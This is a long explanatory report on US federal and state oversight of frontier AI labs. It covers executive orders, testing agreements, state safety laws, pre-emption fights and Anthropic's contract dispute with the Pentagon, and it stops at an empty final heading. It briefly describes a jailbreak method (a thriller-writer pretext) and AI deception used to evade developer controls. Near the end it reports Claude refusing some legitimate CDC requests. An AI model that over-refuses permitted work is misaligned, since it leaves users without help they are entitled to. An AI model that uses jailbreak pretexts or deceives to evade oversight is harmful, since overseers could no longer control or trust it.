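# Disputes between the US government and AI developers over frontier AI oversight

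## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States, and with what powers

Since 2025, US federal officials and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have clashed over what customers may do with those models, when the companies may release them and who gets to use them first. The disputes have involved contract talks, two federal courts, an export order and a series of executive orders, which are written instructions from the President to federal agencies. They are scattered this way largely because the United States has no agency responsible for approving AI models. Officials who want to influence these decisions have had to rely on laws that Congress wrote about other subjects, such as military purchasing and exports.

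### The companies and the officials

The companies that develop these models, usually called labs, include Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Few firms own enough data centres to train and run such models, so several labs rent computing power from cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon and Google also hold stakes in Anthropic, although Google competes with it, and Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI. All three cloud companies resell labs' models to their own customers as well, so an order against a lab can cost them money.

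The White House sets the government's general policy on frontier AI. Executive orders bind federal agencies, but they can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power. Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards body, houses CAISI, the centre that tests AI models.

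The Department of Defense, or Pentagon (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), deals with AI developers mainly as a customer. *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies in July 2025. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, has long experience of breaking into computers and defending them. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the NSA's director decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also has the Treasury lead a clearinghouse for software flaws and help design a voluntary review of new models.

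The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress writes the statutes all these agencies rely on, approves their funding, and can investigate both the agencies and the companies.

### Frontier models and the limits on their use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about 50 partners in April 2026 but withheld from the public, citing how capable it was at finding and exploiting software flaws. There is no natural threshold for what counts as a frontier model. President Biden's 2023 order set one based on the amount of computing used in training, while Trump's 2026 order uses classified tests of cyber ability.

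Labs limit what people can do with a model partly through safeguards, which are measures built into or around the model to stop it from helping with prohibited tasks. For example, a filter can recognise a request for working malicious code and block the answer. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release in June 2026, it described the product as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". On Anthropic's account, then, safeguards made it possible to release a model of that class to the public.

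A usage policy is a lab's set of rules on what customers may do, applied through its contracts. Anthropic, for example, has insisted that the Pentagon should not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. In a negotiation, a lab can waive such a rule for one customer without changing the software. But unless a technical safeguard also enforces the rule, a customer can break it without any technical workaround.

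A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user who has been refused a program for breaking into computers might say he needs working code for a thriller he is writing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A regulator therefore has to choose whether to judge a model by what it does with its safeguards on or by what it could do without them. Biden's order took the second, stricter approach, and its definition included models with dangerous abilities even if the developer supplied safeguards against their use.

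### The absence of a licence

No federal statute requires a lab to get a licence or similar approval before training or releasing a frontier model, whereas a new medicine needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it goes on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a federal approach that has relied largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, partnerships with industry and agencies' existing authorities. Proposals to change this include the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before release, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft that covers transparency and security testing.

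Executive Order 14409 continued the voluntary approach. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold by law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department reportedly used one of those powers, export control, to restrict two Anthropic models. This did not contradict the order's text, but a lab that had read the June order as a promise to leave releases alone would have had some reason to feel misled.

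### What officials can compel

The government's simplest power is as a customer. An agency can write conditions into a contract and refuse to buy from a lab that rejects them, but it cannot make the lab sign. These contracts are small relative to the largest labs' revenue. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue, an annual figure projected from current sales, at $14 billion in February 2026 and above $47 billion in May, so a contract worth $200 million in total was less than 1.5 per cent of one year's sales even at the lower figure. An agency that stops buying can also lose tools it relies on. Defence and intelligence agencies had reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and when Trump told agencies to stop using it, he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out.

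A supply chain risk designation goes further than a refusal to buy. It is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier's products from covered government work, including work that other companies do under contract. The government can therefore use it to make contractors remove a lab's model from that work, but not to make the lab change the model or its usage policy. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes with different tests, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. A federal judge in California struck down the section 3252 designation in August 2026, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation a month later.

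Export controls require a government licence before a product or technology goes to foreign countries or persons. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. The Commerce Department can use these controls to make a company withhold a product or technology from foreigners, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. The controls do not formally restrict American customers. In June 2026, however, Anthropic responded to a restriction on foreign nationals by switching off two models for everyone, which had nearly the same effect as a recall while it lasted.

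The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only statute on the list that can force a company to supply the government. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, describes each part of the law. Title I lets the President require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies, which companies are not required to accept. Title VII contains miscellaneous provisions, including the authority to collect information from industry, which Biden used for AI.

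In February 2026 Pentagon officials threatened to use the act to obtain Anthropic's software even without the company's agreement, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, interpreted this as a threat to use Title I and called it "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of the act. It also pointed out that Biden's precedent makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all. But a power to ask for records is narrower than a power to take the product. According to the Congressional Research Service, Title I also requires the President to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without appreciable hardship in the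 civilian market. An AI model does not clearly meet these conditions, because its maker can copy it at will and competitors offer substitutes. It is also unclear whether a duty to accept a contract would require Anthropic to drop its usage policy, which was the point in dispute.

Most of the Defense Production Act's authorities were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A bill before Congress, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would extend them for five years and confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would make a threat like the one against Anthropic harder to carry out. After the expiry date, the administration was still planning to use the act to raise petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

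Consumer protection law applies to AI labs as it does to any other business. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as advertising a safeguard that a lab does not have or breaking its published promises about customers' data. The commission can compel documents and testimony during an investigation, then seek an order that binds the company's conduct for years. It has no power to examine a model before release, and it usually begins work after someone has complained of harm.

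Congressional committees can hold hearings, request documents and issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. A committee cannot force a lab to withdraw a model or the Pentagon to buy one; Congress would have to pass a law to do that. Committees can also oversee federal agencies, and the Congressional Research Service lists oversight of the Pentagon's authority to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk among members' options.

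Informal pressure, which includes private meetings, public criticism and requests, has no legal force. Its strength comes from the formal powers that the same officials could use. At the February meeting between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, officials presented the designation and the Defense Production Act as consequences of a refusal. Milder requests can exert some of the same pressure. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, noted that nobody yet knows whether the 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or are bidding for government contracts. Informal pressure is probably the hardest of the powers to assess from outside, because successful requests leave little public record.

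### Federal arrangements from 2023 to 2026

The first federal arrangement specifically for frontier AI was voluntary. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems for security before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information on risks and on attempts to get round safeguards. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which amount to the model itself. The companies further committed to labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what their systems could and could not do, and ways for outsiders to report flaws.

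The commitments were not binding. They applied only to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, as JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* noted, so they did not cover products already on sale. Eight more companies joined in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and announced a forthcoming executive order.

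*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to turn some of the companies' promises into legal duties. It directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception.

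A company under this duty had to report its training activities and plans, who owned and held the model weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce settled on a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running nonstop at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

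The order also directed Commerce to propose rules under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber use. Section 4.2 required the labs only to disclose information. A company that reported alarming test results had met the requirement, and the section did not give Commerce the power to stop the model's release.

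Following the order, the government set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST described in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each agreement gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Congressional Research Service observes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include all frontier AI companies.

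Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, ending the presidential mandate for the reporting duty. A second order that month set out his approach of reducing regulatory burdens on AI. An order against state AI rules followed in December 2025, and recommendations to Congress for a unified federal approach in March 2026, according to *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The July 2023 commitments had never been binding, so he did not need to revoke them.

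On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The tone had changed, but much of the work carried over. The department kept the centre inside NIST and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. These examples leave out the evasion of human control, which Biden's order had named. New tasks included looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and guarding against foreign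 regulation that the administration considers burdensome to American technology.

The testing agreements also survived, in altered form. In May 2026, a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under memoranda renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements that month. CAISI could therefore get access to new models from five companies, but only with their consent.

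## State AI safety laws and the federal effort to override them

Federal agencies test frontier models only with the developers' consent, so the binding rules on frontier AI safety in the United States have come from the states. The Trump administration and much of the industry want federal law to pre-empt (override) those rules. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute or court ruling had done so.

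### The 2025 moratorium

The first federal attempt to override state AI laws was a clause in the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to *Senate Passes OBBBA Without AI Moratorium, Preserving State Authority*, the House version would have stopped states from enacting or enforcing AI laws for ten years, including existing laws in states such as California. Tene estimated in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that it would have halted more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures. The clause set no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

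Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes.

Microsoft and Meta made the measure their top priority, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, also supported it. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return.

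Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a *New York Times* essay that June, Amodei accepted that inconsistent state laws were a reasonable worry. But he argued that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this quickly, and that the moratorium would leave the country with neither state rules nor a federal policy. He wanted Congress to require labs to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. Anthropic was therefore objecting to pre-emption without a federal standard, and it has kept that position since.

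Democrats were united against the moratorium, so a few Republican defections were enough to endanger it. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republican dissenters feared deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), job losses and an intrusion on states' rights. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the whole budget bill if the moratorium stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

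Senator Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort in the Senate, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Blackburn then joined Democrats and Senator Susan Collins in backing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, with only Senator Thom Tillis voting against it. Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once they had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition.

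### What the state laws require

California had earlier come close to enacting a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and remain able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

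Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

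SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Like Biden's reporting rule, SB 53 does not let the government stop a release.

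New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law while asking for a federal one. In 2026, California extended its own rules towards outside checks with SB 813, which covers independent bodies that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which covers AI auditors. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

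The labs' complaint about a patchwork therefore has some basis, though a lab can meet both the 72-hour and the 15-day deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The statutes' different definitions of an incident are harder to reconcile, because a lab may have to assess the same event separately under each one.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company bends regulation to its own benefit, for example through rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, wrote that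 he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei responded more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that harming startups would make no commercial sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also listed the company's work with federal agencies and said AI should be a matter of "policy over politics", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Reid Hoffman,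 the LinkedIn co-founder and investor, publicly sided with Anthropic.

Sacks was right that Anthropic had worked for state regulation, since it had fought the moratorium and endorsed SB 53. But he offered no evidence in his post that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that favours pre-emption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025. Many of them had little to do with frontier safety. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, citing the Brookings Institution, lists as typical subjects limits on deepfakes and disclosure to customers that they are talking to a chatbot.

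The revenue threshold is also good evidence against the claim about startups, because it puts the heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors. It does not rule out a weaker version of Sacks's argument. Anthropic already published a safety policy of the kind SB 53 requires, so complying cost it less than it would cost a large rival without one. A company known for caution may also gain customers when people worry about AI. Anthropic would have these incentives whether or not its fears were sincere, so they do not show that it acted in bad faith.

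### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order intended to achieve through federal agencies part of what the Senate had refused. In it he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and argued that some states regulate beyond their borders. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to produce false results.

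The order directed the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make states with such laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the federal broadband programme, known as BEAD. These funds were meant for uses other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.

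Two independent regulators also received instructions. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers, on the theory that such laws would force companies to deceive their customers.

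Trump's advisers also had to draft a bill for Congress. The bill could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the bill, so the task force can still challenge state laws on those subjects.

None of this repeals a state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and valid agency regulations override conflicting state law, but a president's instructions to his own departments do not. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress barred states from regulating fares, routes and services. To block a state rule, the task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids it. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW that the President had no "free-standing authority"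 to challenge state AI laws or punish states for them.

The administration's best argument is that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. A lab usually trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules can shape a product used by people who have no vote in California. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on pork from closely confined pigs, rejecting a broad rule against state laws that have effects in other states. A law that requires disclosures from both in-state and out-of-state developers would be hard to challenge on this ground. Federal agencies also need authority from Congress to impose funding conditions on states.

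### Lawsuits, letters and broadband money

The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026. Its most visible case is a suit that xAI filed on 9 April to block Colorado's law before it took effect on 30 June. The department asked to join the suit two weeks later. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) sets out the arguments. xAI claimed that the law would force it to change the output of its Grok model, in breach of the First Amendment. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it allowed companies to use AI to increase diversity while banning other unequal treatment.

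No court ruled on these claims. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to replace the original law, but Colorado had already postponed it once because of doubts within the state.

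In August the department filed in support of another xAI lawsuit, which challenges Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. Neither case would directly test a frontier safety law such as SB 53.

The FTC voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft's reasoning, federal law would implicitly override a statute like Colorado's where the two conflict. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the version the draft mentioned by the time of the vote. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

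The administration had a clearer success in Utah, without using a lawsuit or a funding condition. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote and plans to bring the legislation back.

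The threat to withhold broadband money took shape more slowly. About $21 billion of the programme's $42.45 billion remained after states had made their construction plans. In September the Commerce Department assigned some of this to new construction and left other uses for later guidance. That guidance would also have to name the states that lose money over their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance on 30 September. New Hampshire alone had nearly $200 million waiting. The uncertainty may itself discourage legislators from passing AI laws, because they cannot tell what a new one would cost their state.

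### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light federal regulation. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million in 2026, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees, which focus on state elections.

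The rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules and opposes pre-emption without a strong federal standard. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presents the first donation as campaign support, but Anthropic (2026) states that neither donation may be used to influence an election. Even with this restriction, money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million personally.

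The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June, which Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge, using federal election records, counted $21.3 million between the two groups. OpenAI's president funded the campaign against Bores, although the company had welcomed the RAISE Act six months earlier.

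The defeat also caused problems for his opponents. Public First's nonprofit said it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organisers attributed this to a backlash against such spending (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

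NDTV Profit reported that Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Wiener, compared with 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future backed. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, which makes its record less impressive. In its largest general election effort, the network and an allied committee spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina. The network also backed Byron Donalds, who received more than $2 million of help in his successful campaign for governor of Florida but then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

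### Congress in December 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Later that month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze, warning that companies would use such a clause in court to challenge state laws more widely.

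Obernolte and Trahan introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold as SB 53. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the frontier safety laws. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply general laws such as those against fraud.

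Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned section 9(b) into "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

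A federal floor would give companies that want uniform rules little of what pre-emption was supposed to provide. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel on 1 December that differing state requirements burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

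Fiefia, on the same panel, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep handling subjects such as children's safety and fraud. He objected to the length of the freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections; courts could then resolve any direct conflicts. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had also urged Congress to regulate AI development.

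The new Congress meets in January with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Trahan's version would need Republican votes. It would also need the signature of Trump, who wants a "minimally burdensome" standard. Leading the Future's allies could probably block it, but that would leave the state laws in place, including the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

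## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms

While Anthropic was arguing with the White House over state laws in late 2025, it was negotiating with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. Anthropic gave way on most of its restrictions but kept two, and in early March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

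### How Claude reached classified systems

Anthropic entered military work through established contractors. By November 2024 it had partnered with Palantir, a data analysis company with large defence contracts, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Both offered services that already had federal security authorisation, which made it easier for agencies to adopt Claude. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on partners' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who ruled mostly for Anthropic in this August order, described the negotiations in detail and wrote that the facts in the order were undisputed except where she noted otherwise.

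The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret work. In July 2025 it also gave the company a direct contract worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were all to develop AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The Pentagon did not say which missions the agents would support, but it had said it wanted AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection.

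Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to combine data from many sources, analyse intelligence and identify targets. Maven relied on multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. Claude was later slow to remove because it was part of another company's product.

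This arrangement left Anthropic with little control over its model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each version before using it. After that, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block answers, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans.

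### "All lawful uses" and the two exceptions

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to such terms by late February, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

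Anthropic's two remaining exceptions were for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human in the loop. The two positions differ only where the law permits one of these uses, which the Pentagon's clause would allow and Anthropic's would not. For example, the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers, so under the Pentagon's clause it could have used Claude to analyse them in bulk.

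The Pentagon sent what it called its best and final offer on the night of 25 February, according to CBS News, as cited by Common Dreams. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

### The Pentagon's case

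The Pentagon's main argument was that Anthropic lacked the democratic authority to restrict the military, since voters choose the President and Congress writes the laws that bind the military, while Anthropic is unelected. In April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belonged to the Commander-in-Chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the military would also have to fight under rules that varied by contract.

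Officials also argued that a supplier's conditions make a system unreliable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. During a missile attack there might be no time for such a call. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the think tank's court brief supporting the government. The brief argued that a vendor's power to withhold access or set conditions on it can create operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

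Anthropic could reply that declining to sell for two purposes does not give it a veto over military decisions. Hegseth himself said the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to one. The contractual bans could not make Claude stop working in the middle of an operation.

This reply only partly resolves the problem. A commander could still lose time while military lawyers decided whether the contract allowed a mission. A lab can also train a model to refuse some requests that the contract permits. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but the example shows why a customer might worry about refusals it had not agreed to.

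### Anthropic's case

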